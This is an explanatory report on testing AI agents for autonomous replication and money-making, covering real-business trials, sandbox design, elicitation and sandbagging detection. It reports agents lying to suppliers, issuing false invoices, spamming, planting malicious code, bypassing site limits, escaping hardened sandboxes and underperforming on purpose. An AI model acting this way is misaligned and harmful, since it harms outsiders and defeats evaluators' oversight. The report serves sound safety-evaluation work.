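Andon Labs ranks models by profit, so Astra, which spent only $65 per business on advertising, came first without selling anything. According to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), Andon Labs found Astra had calculated that doing nothing would be most profitable, though more from pessimism than from data. Astra was right in a sense, because an untouched account would have beaten all 15 businesses. But Claude's 11 sales are much better evidence than Astra's first place if the aim is to learn which model can persuade strangers to pay for something.

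Bottleneck Labs, another company that tests agents on real businesses, imposed fewer restrictions. Its *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) gave each of seven agents $300, an unlocked computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had earned nothing. Together they had spent about $360 on purchases, and running the models had cost about $2,800. Almost every agent was asleep most of the time, one of them for more than 40 hours straight. In the company's earlier test, *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, an agent took over a working phone app for 24 hours. It gained five users and no revenue, and spent about $100 of its $350.

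Few people could make a new business profitable in three days either, so these losses are weak evidence that agents can't earn money. They do show that a good score in a simulated market doesn't automatically carry over to a real one, where customers aren't guaranteed. Longer tests would be more informative. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month, and Anthropic thought it came close to succeeding.

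### What a score in money captures and misses

Money is an attractive measure because an agent can't earn it with a plausible plan alone. It has to find suppliers, set prices, track stock and recover from mistakes, and the final balance reflects all of this. The balance can also be compared directly with the cost of servers. For replication, the important quantity is what remains after the agent has paid its own running costs.

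AutoVend's results on this measure can show which agent manages stock better, but not whether an agent could support itself, because the income was simulated. The researchers supplied the machines and the customers, and they chose the profit margins, which were 30% to 40% for drinks and higher for snacks. Under those conditions, the gains look alarming. Even GPT-6.1 Sol, the least economical of the five models, gained more than 1,100 yuan for every dollar of model fees, and DeepSeek gained about 31,000. In Bottleneck Labs' real test, the running costs were $2,800 and there was no income.

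A balance also doesn't show how the agent got the money. In Andon Labs' September 2026 tests, all three new models deceived suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misled suppliers about terms already agreed. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes an earlier Claude model inventing rival bids, breaking agreements with other agents and ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds.

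It's unclear from Vending-Bench whether honest agents earn less. The subtitle of Andon Labs' post *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* is "Better Alignment, Worse Performance", and the model did behave better than its predecessors, though it still did some price-fixing. It didn't lie about refunds. But on its highest setting it also reasoned at much greater length than Opus 4.7, so the scaffold had to condense its history more than twice as often, and this could just as easily have hurt its earnings. Opus 5.5 deceived its suppliers and still earned less than Opus 5.

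The 2023 definition of ARA counts cybercrime as a way of earning money, so evaluators testing for this capability can't simply discard money an agent earns dishonestly. They have to ask whether the same trick would work outside the simulation. A language model playing a wholesaler may accept an invented price history that a real wholesaler would check.

Bottleneck Labs' test shows some of what can happen when agents deal with real people. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that service providers blocked it. It then sent strangers more than $12,000 in invoices for work it hadn't done. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them so much spam that one recipient complained publicly. None of this brought in any money, but the company cancelled the invoices immediately, so nobody knows whether a few recipients would have paid. If they had, the agent's score would have gone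 up. Evaluators who want to know both what an agent can earn and how it behaves have to read the transcripts and report honest and dishonest income separately.

### Doing paid work

An agent could also earn money by doing jobs for other people, the first example in the 2023 definition. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports on six models that attempted real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch AI's index of general capabilities.

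A client with a small budget may still pay for work that a research group would send back, and an agent can take on many small jobs at once. The test also covers only the work. A freelancer has to find clients, win their trust, pass the platform's identity checks and get the payment into a usable account, and an agent that does the job well could still fail at any of these. Andon Labs' real-money test included the selling, and one of Claude's businesses there, Translated by Tomorrow, made a single sale and lost $104.

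### Component tests and end-to-end tests

RepliBench and SOCK are collections of component tests, in which the agent attempts each step of replication separately. An end-to-end test would require the agent to complete all the steps in sequence, from earning money to keeping a copy running on a machine it had paid for.

Component tests cost less to run and are easier to contain than end-to-end tests, and they show where an agent fails. They also give earlier warning. If replication has four independent stages and an agent's success rate on each rises from 50% to 90%, its chance of completing all four rises from about 6% to about 66%. Someone running only the end-to-end test would see almost nothing but failures at the start, even though the agent already succeeded at each stage half the time.

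Component tests can miss failures because evaluators prepare a clean start for each test. In a real chain, the agent starts each stage with whatever it left behind in the previous one. The 2023 phishing agent wrote a personalised email to its target, but used facts about the wrong person. If the researchers had tested email writing separately and supplied the correct facts, they would have missed this failure. The agent also has to keep its earlier gains while it works on later stages, for example by keeping the bank from closing its account.

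An agent's average score on component tasks can overstate its chance of completing the whole chain. Suppose an agent succeeds 80% of the time at earning money, 70% at renting computing power, 30% at installing a copy of itself and 20% at keeping the copy running. Its average is 50%, but if success at each stage is independent of the others, its chance of completing all four is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.2, or about 3.4%.

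The four scores don't show that the stages are independent, though. Suppose that in 100 attempts at the whole chain, the agent installs a copy properly in 30 and could keep one running in 20. If it also gets through every other stage in those 20, perhaps because it planned carefully in them, it completes the chain 20% of the time. If the 30 and the 20 don't overlap, it never completes the chain. The scores alone are therefore compatible with any completion rate from 0% to 20%.

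The upper limit of this range is more useful. An agent can't complete a chain more often than it completes the hardest necessary stage, so a very low score on one stage can support an inability argument even if the other scores are high. AISI uses RepliBench this way, treating failure on the component tasks as evidence that a model probably can't replicate, but not treating success on all of them as proof that it can.

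Even the upper limit assumes that the agent gets one try at each stage. If it could try each stage five times, and the tries were independent, its chance of completing the chain in the example would rise from 3.4% to about 56%. Only some real obstacles allow repeated tries. An agent can apply to another server company after a rejection, but it may not get another chance after someone notices the copy and shuts it down.

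Evaluators can narrow the range without running the whole chain by joining neighbouring stages. For example, they could have an agent rent a server and then install a copy of itself there, with any mistakes it made during setup still in place. RepliBench's recursive replication task similarly checks whether an agent's copy can make a copy of its own. The real-business tests join all the steps of a single stage, earning money, and they suggest that the links between steps matter a great deal. In 2025, AISI found that models did well on simplified tasks about getting money and computing power, but more than a year later newer models started 15 real businesses and all of them lost money.

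## Building the test environment and containing the agent

For each task in the 2023 pilot, Kinniment and colleagues wrote instructions for the agent and for the staff running the test, who had to know how to prepare the starting state, when to interrupt the agent and fake the result of an action, and how to judge the outcome. How staff prepare the starting state and fake results largely determines how closely a test resembles the real situation and whether the agent can hurt anyone during it.

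### Real, copied and simulated services

When an agent tries to rent a server or send an email, something has to respond. Evaluators can connect the agent to the real service, install a copy of the service's software on their own machines, or write a program that imitates the service.

| Service | What the evaluator gains | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Real | The agent meets real prices, sign-up forms and fraud checks, including obstacles nobody thought of | The agent can harm outsiders or spend real money, and the service may change between runs |
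| Copied | The agent can use all the software's features, and every run gets the same version | Staff have to install the software and fill it with believable data, and no outside company is watching for abuse |
| Simulated | Staff control what happens, and runs are cheap | The agent meets only what the simulation's authors thought of |

The 2023 pilot relied heavily on real services. Its tasks had agents look things up on Wikipedia, set up a server on Amazon's cloud, and place a phone call through Twilio, a company that lets programs make calls. One task asked for that day's ten most-read BBC articles. The right answer changes constantly, so agents that attempt the task a week apart get slightly different tests, and a person has to look up the answer each time. A saved copy of the website would have fixed both problems with almost no loss of realism for a task this simple.

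Working software matters more when an agent might do something unexpected. The agent that renamed itself "Alex Turner" could do so only because its company chat had working account settings. If the evaluators had written a basic chat that could only read and send messages, the agent could not have impersonated a colleague, and nobody would have discovered that it would try.

Simulations are most useful for comparing agents. In Vending-Bench, for example, every agent faces the same market, even if that market is a poor guide to real customers.

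Sometimes evaluators can't use the real service. Sending a forged ID to a real bank would be a crime, so an agent's score on RepliBench's identity check depends partly on how well AISI imitated a bank. This limitation matters because identity checks are among the obstacles most likely to stop an agent in the real world.

### Who plays the people

Most ways of earning money or gaining access involve other people, and in the 2023 pilot, staff played those people. A human overseer often reviewed actions with outside effects before the scaffold carried them out, and generally intercepted messages to real people. In the phishing task, overseers were supposed to redirect the agent's emails to their own addresses and reply as the targeted student.

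An overseer playing the student can respond sensibly to almost anything an agent writes. But the overseer knows the email is fake and follows written rules about how the student should react, so the task measures whether the email is convincing by those rules, not how many students it would fool.

Human overseers are also slow. If an overseer spends 30 seconds checking each action, a run of 500 actions takes more than four hours to check, and 122 such runs take more than 500 hours. In Vending-Bench and SurvAIval, a language model plays the human roles instead. SurvAIval's 6,944 runs would otherwise have needed a very large staff.

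A model that answers the agent's messages in place of a person may be easier or harder to fool than a person would be. It also words its replies differently each time, so two runs can diverge even if the agent starts the same way. When the company behind the model retires it, evaluators can no longer strictly compare new results with old ones. They can at least check how easily the model is fooled by having staff answer a sample of the same messages and comparing the results.

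Leaving people out of the test environment is the safest choice because the agent then has no one to deceive, but it also excludes people who might stop the agent. In AISI's July incident, the agent's malicious code failed because a human maintainer rejected it. AISI also reports that a member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only inside a secure, isolated environment. A test without people would not have shown the deception or the reasons it failed.

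### Internet access

A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions from affecting anything outside it. Evaluators often build one from virtual machines, which are software imitations of computers. If the agent deletes every file on its virtual machine, the physical computer running it is unharmed, and staff can start a new virtual machine.

Whether to give the agent internet access is a separate decision from whether to isolate it in a virtual machine. A secure virtual machine with an open connection keeps the agent out of the evaluators' other systems but doesn't stop it from emailing a stranger. AISI's cyber tests used this setup because the agents needed to download tools, and AISI wanted them to have what a capable human attacker would have. Without access, an agent might fail because it was missing a file, and an evaluator might mistake this for a lack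 of ability. Blocking access limits tests of resource acquisition even more, since many of the routes an agent might find, such as an obscure hosting company with lax checks, exist only on the real internet.

Even a closed sandbox can reveal information to the agent inside it. In April 2026, AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform. Without breaking out, and despite AISI's countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. An agent that knows it is running on a safety institute's computers has a strong hint that it is in a test, and it may behave differently.

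### Resetting the starting state

Evaluators run each scenario many times and want every run to start from the same point. Inside a sandbox, they can do this easily by saving the virtual machine before the test and restoring it afterwards. In 2023 a person did much of the preparation by hand, for example by placing a file on the machine or making sure the agent had a fresh cloud account. Kinniment and colleagues also set their models to always choose the most likely next piece of text, which makes an agent's behaviour easier to reproduce.

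Evaluators can't restore the outside world this way. A service provider that blocked an agent for spamming, as happened to Qwen 3.8 in Bottleneck Labs' test, may still be blocking its address when the next run begins. A person who has noticed one suspicious message will check the next more carefully.

In AISI's July runs, later agents could use what an earlier one had left on GitHub. Restoring the virtual machines couldn't have removed this material, so the later agents started with help that the first one didn't have. Statistics that treat the runs as independent would therefore be wrong.

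Evaluators who do use live services can give each run new accounts and addresses, then check the transcript afterwards and delete whatever the agent left behind. They may need the service's help, as when AISI had to work with GitHub to remove what was left from the July runs.

### Checking that the task can be solved

Evaluators learn very little from an agent's failure if the task was impossible. They can check that it is possible by having a person, or a script that a person wrote, complete it from the agent's starting state with the agent's tools.

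Using the agent's tools for the check matters. In the 2023 phishing run, the agent couldn't type into a box on a web page because the browsing tool had listed a part of the page that was outside the visible window. An overseer had to scroll the page before the typing would work. Someone checking the task in an ordinary browser would have seen nothing wrong.

Whether a task can be solved also affects safety, as the faulty prompt in some of AISI's July runs suggests. AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break the rules, although some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed. AISI is now adding checks that each task is correctly specified and that the intended solution works. Evaluators who use live websites have to repeat these checks, because a change such as a new login page can make a previously solvable task impossible.

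### The July 2026 incident

AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one. A cyber range is a simulated network in which an agent has to solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI tested seven models on the two ranges, in a total of 122 runs. Its cyber tests normally gave models open internet access and disabled their misuse filters, because AISI wanted to measure the most that the models could do. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI hadn't explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do online.

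Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Besides the attempt to plant malicious code in an open-source project, agents contacted real people to try to deceive them, and left instructions where they thought other AI systems might follow them.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took no such action in their 44 runs. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, and some later agents built on what that agent found, so these results don't show that Mythos 5 does this about a fifth of the time.

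The agents reached the outside world through a connection that AISI had deliberately left open. None of them broke out of the sandbox or attacked AISI's own systems, so a stronger sandbox of the same design would have made no difference.

AISI discovered the problem on the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines involved. Later that day, Pinsent Masons reports, AISI disabled access to the tested models for all users and briefed authorities including the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cybersecurity agency.

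The response took an hour, but the activity had started up to three days earlier. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. It acknowledges that in several cases the outcome depended on human vigilance alone, which wouldn't reliably stop a more capable agent.

### What AISI changed

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that it had made three changes with the NCSC's support:

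- Internet access has tighter limits. AISI had already used detailed network controls in its other evaluations, and it now requires staff to justify access instead of granting it by default.
- Monitoring runs during the evaluation and is meant to flag or block actions outside the task's scope as they happen.
- AISI has reassessed the design of the tests and their environments. Designers are to assume that a capable model may try to exceed its task, and to limit in advance how far it could get.

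AISI calls this the first phase of the work and has resumed most of its evaluations. Other work was unfinished at the time of its August incident report, including a search of past evaluations for similar behaviour that had gone unnoticed, and an independent review by METR whose scope the two organisations were still deciding.

Live monitoring would probably have helped most in July. The 19 actions happened over as many as three days, so even a slow monitor could have interrupted them. Live monitoring would help less against an agent that does its damage in one step.

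### Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) contrasts AISI's case with Anthropic's, where the agents were online by accident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests, all built by the same outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet.

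Claude was therefore attacking real computers after being told that they were simulated, so the incidents are weak evidence about what it would do if it knew the computers were real. They are much better evidence that evaluators shouldn't trust their own description of a sandbox. The evaluators could have checked the sandbox before starting by trying to reach an outside website from inside it.

The incidents were also hard to find afterwards. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. That search missed a set of transcripts, and the fourth incident, from January 2026, was not found until August. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found no further incidents as serious as the four. Searching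 old transcripts is useful, but it can't prevent incidents.

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) added a set of milder cases involving real websites. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic grouped what Claude had done into four categories:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
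- submitting a sensitive form when it shouldn't have;
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
- using link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for loading web pages.

Anthropic judged that these cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) describes one case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a tip about a homicide. The model wrote that it might have information and had seen someone matching the description. It left the name and contact fields empty.

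A copy of the police form would have shown the same behaviour without sending a false tip to anyone. Many tests that use live websites probably don't need to. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. That leaves open what to do about internal use, where agents may need the web to do real work.

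### The cost of cutting off the network

Closing the network protects outsiders, but it makes the test less like the situation it is meant to predict. If AISI had run its July evaluation offline, none of the 19 actions could have happened, and AISI wouldn't have learned that its agents would take them. An evaluator might then have reported that no agent had acted against anyone on the internet, which would have been true only because no agent could. However, AISI learned about the behaviour from actions against people who had never agreed to take part.

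One compromise is to allow only the sites that a task needs. This would keep an agent off unrelated websites, but it could still do harm on some of the useful ones. On GitHub, for example, an agent can get software tools but can also contact many people. Agents may also find ways around the limits, as Claude did with link shorteners.

Another approach is to build an offline environment large enough to give the agent plenty to work with. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described combining this with several layers of isolation, so that one failure doesn't expose everything. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that in July of that year, OpenAI's models autonomously breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during safety testing.

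OpenAI then had its strongest models attack the barriers. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new paths, and communicate between tasks that OpenAI had isolated from one another. Developers should therefore test whether an "offline" environment really is offline, and repeat the test with each stronger model. AISI has a benchmark, SandboxEscapeBench, that measures whether agents can break out of their sandboxes. It has also used AI models to look for misconfigurations in its research platform. That kind of search might have caught the mistake behind Anthropic's four incidents, but it wouldn't have prevented AISI's own, since the open connection was intentional.

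Evaluators can also recreate a real incident as a simulation. In September 2026, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people rely on, as the agent tried to do in July. Simulations therefore let evaluators observe at least some of this behaviour without involving strangers, but it is less clear how well the rates carry over to real systems. An agent that suspects it is in a simulation might behave better because someone is watching, or worse because nobody can get hurt. Simulations of past incidents also won't reveal new kinds of misbehaviour, whereas AISI's open connection did reveal one.

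For tests that still need a live connection, evaluators can limit the damage in advance. Australian government guidance, *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), recommends working out how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions and network access. It also recommends giving the agent few permissions, using login credentials that expire quickly and are easy to revoke, and rehearsing an emergency shutdown. It warns against relying only on prompts or the model's built-in safeguards. That warning matters particularly in tests of maximum capability, where evaluators have often switched some of those safeguards off. Telling the July agents to leave strangers alone would have been sensible, but the evaluators would still have needed a way to stop an agent that ignored the instruction.

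Evaluators can reasonably run most attempts offline and use the live connection for only a few, with a person approving each action that affects the outside world, as in 2023. A few live runs are enough to discover unexpected obstacles, but not to estimate how often an agent overcomes them or does something rare and harmful.

Some testers told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks to study a model before its release, and that large, accurate tests of security skills are becoming too expensive to build. A tester with four days can't build a convincing copy of the internet, and will probably have to choose between a crude simulation and the real internet. A tester who chooses the simulation should list the routes that the agent couldn't try alongside the results, because the agent's failure in the simulation is no evidence that those routes would have failed too.

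## Getting the agent to perform at its best

An agent that fails a test gets the same score of zero whether its model lacks the ability or something else held it back. For example, the scaffold may have cut off half the instructions, the model may have refused to try, or the agent may have run out of tokens, the short pieces of text (usually a bit less than a word) that models read and write.

Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability in a test. Evaluators can improve the scaffold and tools, allow more tokens or time, let the agent try again, train the model further, and keep refusals from ending the run. They have to decide how far to go, because each of these takes money and staff time.

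### Why test the strongest plausible agent

Kinniment and colleagues argued that a risk assessment should consider the most powerful agents people might build from a model, allowing for better scaffolds and training than the evaluators have. In its guidelines on elicitation, METR (2024) gives three reasons for this:

- Someone may modify the model. A thief, an employee of the developer, or anyone at all if the weights are public could train it to be more capable.
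- Users of a widely available model will try many prompts and tools. Evaluators can't easily put a limit on what all those people will find, even if the weights stay secure.
- The developer may have adjusted the model to fail the particular tasks in the test while keeping most of the underlying ability. This is harder to get away with if evaluators actively try to improve the score.

METR aims to measure what agents could do after a moderate amount of further work, not to find the best agent that could ever exist. What counts as plausible also depends on the threat. If an agent uses $5,000 worth of computing to complete a task, that's weak evidence that it could support itself, since it would have to earn that money back. But a government that wanted a single break-in might consider $5,000 cheap.

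### Scaffold and tools

Some improvements to a scaffold are tiny. In the 2023 pilot, GPT-4 sometimes calculated a value in Python without printing it, so it never received the result. The researchers added a sentence to the tool's instructions telling the model to print any output it needed.

More ambitious scaffolds used to make a large difference. AISI compared the strongest models in a basic scaffold with the strongest agents built by outside developers on SWE-bench, a public software engineering benchmark. The gap was largest in late 2024, when the best outside scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%. It had narrowed by AISI's December 2025 report. Scaffolds may matter less now, but AISI notes that scores may also have been nearing the benchmark's maximum, or scaffold developers may not have caught up with the newest models.

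A later comparison suggests that elaborate scaffolds add little for at least some recent models. METR usually tests agents with ReAct, a simple loop of actions and results, or Triframe, in which copies of the model propose and rate several actions before the scaffold carries one out. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares these with the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI optimise for their own models, because some people suspected that METR's scaffolds understated what models could do. Neither Claude Code, tested with Claude Opus 4.5, nor Codex, tested with GPT-5, did significantly better. When METR repeatedly resampled its results, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%.

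One likely reason is that the commercial scaffolds are designed for a person to check in. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering to do more if the user wanted, although there was no user. In one task that allowed a limited number of queries, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code used most of them in an automated script that didn't print the answers.

Scaffolds that produce similar scores can use very different numbers of tokens. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found that changing the scaffold moved a model's pass rate by at most 8 percentage points but changed the number of tokens per solved task by a factor of up to 40. In a test with a tight token limit, a scaffold that uses many tokens could therefore make a capable model look weak. Each scaffold also had its own typical failures, which appeared with both models in the study. For example, runs in the OpenCode scaffold tended to idle until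 time ran out.

Evaluators can deal with this by trying several scaffolds and keeping the best one for each model. METR's preliminary results suggest that Opus 4.5 does better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe, so using the same scaffold for both would have put one at a disadvantage.

### Token and time budgets

Token limits now matter more than scaffolds in some tests. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, about 8% of a set of cybersecurity tasks were solved only when agents could use at least 10 million tokens, and some took up to 50 million. AISI also estimated the length of task that the best models would complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased this estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours.

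Longer tasks need more tokens. Across AISI's cyber tasks and METR's software tasks, agents need thousands of tokens for work a person could do in a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. No model completed The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found gains of up to 59% when the budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens.

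The effect is much smaller on some other benchmarks. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI much larger inference budgets than usual. The gains below are averages across all six.

| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Raised budget | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
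| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (work on a command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Tokens still matter on the two software benchmarks, despite the small gains there. AISI reports that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on them by about 25%, but many evaluators already allow several million. The FrontierMath figure is less certain than it looks, because the study used only 12 of its problems and the gain varied a lot between models. HealthBench is the clearest case where extra tokens barely helped. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running the code it has written.

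Newer models generally gained more from large budgets. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two independent runs. Later models had more tasks within reach on all six benchmarks in this analysis (the five above and AISI's cyber challenges), and on five of the six they also solved those tasks more consistently. Testing with a low budget can therefore understate progress between models as well as each model's ability. For models released over the preceding year, AISI's estimated trend in cyber ability was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

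Evaluators can check whether the token budget was large enough by plotting the success rate against tokens used. If the curve is still rising at the limit, the score is only a lower bound. METR saw such a curve for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code at 8 million tokens, so it repeated the measurement with 32 million, and the result barely changed. A rising curve is a good reason to rerun the test with more tokens, but evaluators can't tell from it how much the score will improve.

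Time limits can cause similar problems. If many runs share the same model service, an agent may wait minutes for its next reply and then fail because a login page expired during the delay.

### One success in ten, or ten out of ten

Giving an agent more attempts can make a rare success likely. If it succeeds 10% of the time and the attempts are independent, it has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. But an agent that succeeds 90% of the time has only about a 35% chance (0.9^10) of succeeding ten times in a row.

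The 65% figure applies to threats where one success is enough and failures have little consequence, such as trying to open an account with ten cloud companies. The 35% figure applies to threats where the agent must succeed every time. For example, an agent might have to pass ten weekly security checks to keep a copy of itself running, and the first failure would lead to a shutdown. If the agent gets only one try, as it might when stealing its weights, the right figure is its ordinary success rate.

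In practice, an agent's attempts at a task are often far from independent, because some tasks are beyond its ability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

If the agent succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, its average success rate is 50%. Treating every attempt as an independent coin toss would give a 99.9% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and a 0.1% chance of ten successes in a row. With METR's three groups, the chances are about 67% and 33%. An evaluator who used only the average would greatly overestimate how much retrying would help and greatly underestimate how reliable the agent is on the tasks it can do.

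Repeating each task and counting the successes is safer than relying on a single run, but a few runs still can't distinguish an impossible task from a hard one. An agent with a 10% success rate will fail six times in a row about 53% of the time.

Retrying also helps more if the agent can tell when it has succeeded. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit many answers to the same problem. On Humanity's Last Exam, this raised the success rate by 25.2 percentage points when the models learned whether each answer was right, but by only 9.3 points when they didn't. The 9.3-point figure somewhat overstates the gain without feedback, because a run counted as a success if any of its answers was correct, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. Retrying is therefore likely to help more with guessing a password, where the agent quickly finds out whether an attempt worked, than with writing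 a business plan, where it may never find out which draft was best.

### Further training and refusals

Further training can bring out abilities that no prompt or scaffold does. METR recommends at least basic training in following instructions, using tools and acting as an agent. The training doesn't have to target the dangerous ability. In the 2023 pilot, for example, the release version of GPT-4, which had been trained to be helpful and harmless, completed three more tasks than the earlier version. Each task was run only once, so some of the difference could be luck.

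The same kind of training usually teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, which interferes with capability tests. In the pilot's phishing run, refusals made up about 6% of the agent's actions, and any one of them could have ended the attempt. Some models also refuse by wrongly claiming they can't do something, such as use the internet.

METR treats both kinds of refusal as faults in the test, because a little more training would probably remove them. Evaluators can do that training, have staff override refusals during the run, or ask the developer for a "helpful-only" version that hasn't learned to refuse. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends that developers give outside evaluators at least a helpful-only version of the model, without its usual filters.

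If evaluators leave refusals in place, they risk mistaking a refusal for a lack of ability. That would be a serious mistake for a model whose weights might leak. But a test without refusals is more dangerous to run, as AISI's July incident showed, and evaluators can't tell from its results how the released model would behave. They should report how often the model refused separately from what it could do once it stopped refusing.

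### How METR puts this into practice

Evaluators who keep adjusting an agent until it passes a test may end up with an agent that is good only at that test. METR therefore adjusts the agent on a small set of development tasks and measures it on a larger, separate set. Kinniment and colleagues didn't fully separate the two in 2023, because they improved their browsing tool partly by working on the BBC task, which was also in the pilot. This might have inflated the scores, but the agents still failed most of the tasks, so the conclusion that they were far from ARA still held.

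METR now uses the development tasks to choose a scaffold and fix obvious problems, then runs the agent six times on each task in the larger set, about 1,000 runs in all. Staff check whether the agent had enough tokens and whether it cheated on any of the tasks it passed. The runs could finish in about a day if nothing broke, but the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

Evaluators also have to decide which failures to fix. METR's 2024 guidelines sort them by how easily more work would remove them:

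- "Spurious" failures have an easy fix that would work on almost any task. Examples are software bugs, refusals, and submitting an answer unchecked with plenty of tokens left. Evaluators should fix these even during the final test, either by running the task again or by counting the run as a success.
- "Real" failures have no obvious fix, as when a model misunderstands a difficult technical idea. Evaluators should try to reduce these on the development tasks but leave any that appear in the final test.
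- "Tradeoffs" have a fix that helps on some tasks and hurts on others. An agent that checks every step may run out of tokens, but if told to hurry, it may make careless mistakes elsewhere. Evaluators can treat these as spurious, or work on them beforehand and accept what remains.

Fixing failures but leaving successes alone raises scores. That is reasonable when the aim is to avoid underestimating a risk, but it makes two models hard to compare if more effort went into fixing one model's failures. METR also admits that the three categories were informed guesses that it hadn't tested when it published them.

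Evaluators can spot some warning signs without reading every transcript. If an agent does much better on the development tasks than on the final ones, they have probably fitted it too closely to the development tasks. If it often fails easy tasks, something is probably still holding it back. If the total score drops after the evaluators exclude or repeat some runs, someone may be trying to make the model look safe.

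### Sandbagging

All of this assumes that the model is not sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming in a test. Models can sandbag when told to, and AISI found that even open-weight models several generations behind the best could do so subtly. Other research shows that a model can do badly on dangerous tasks while performing normally on harmless ones, which would mislead an evaluator.

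AISI tried to detect sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, with monitors and probes. Monitors are automated reviewers that read what the model writes, including its reasoning, and probes are programs that check its internal activity for signs of deception. In small models, probes worked well on both easy and hard tasks, while monitors got worse as tasks got harder. Both became less accurate when AISI gave a larger model a more complex task with tools. Hard tasks produce more honest mistakes, which a monitor can't easily distinguish from deliberate ones. Sandbagging was also harder to detect when researchers had trained a model to imitate a weaker one than when they had told it to underperform.

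AISI then used a monitor to search more than 2,700 transcripts from its past tests for sandbagging that nobody had asked for. It found no written reasoning that stated an intention to underperform, although a few models detected that they were being tested and acted differently. The search would have missed a model that underperformed without writing down why, or that made its failures look like ordinary mistakes. It also covered only models that AISI had tested by late 2025. The result is decent evidence that those models weren't openly planning to underperform, but much weaker evidence that none of them underperformed on purpose.

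METR had evidence beyond transcripts when it evaluated GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of the model's reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be sandbagging. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about whether the test results could be misleading. The answers made METR more confident, but such a checklist depends on the developer knowing the right answers and giving them honestly. METR expected the approach to need considerable work as models improved.

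Claude Fable 5.2's 12th place on the vending-machine test in November 2026 shows how hard it can be to interpret a low score. The model suspected it was being tested and traded badly, but it may have been holding back or just bad at running a shop. The evaluators could learn more by training the model on similar business tasks and testing it again. A large improvement after very little training would suggest that it already had the ability, though it wouldn't prove that the model had hidden it on purpose.

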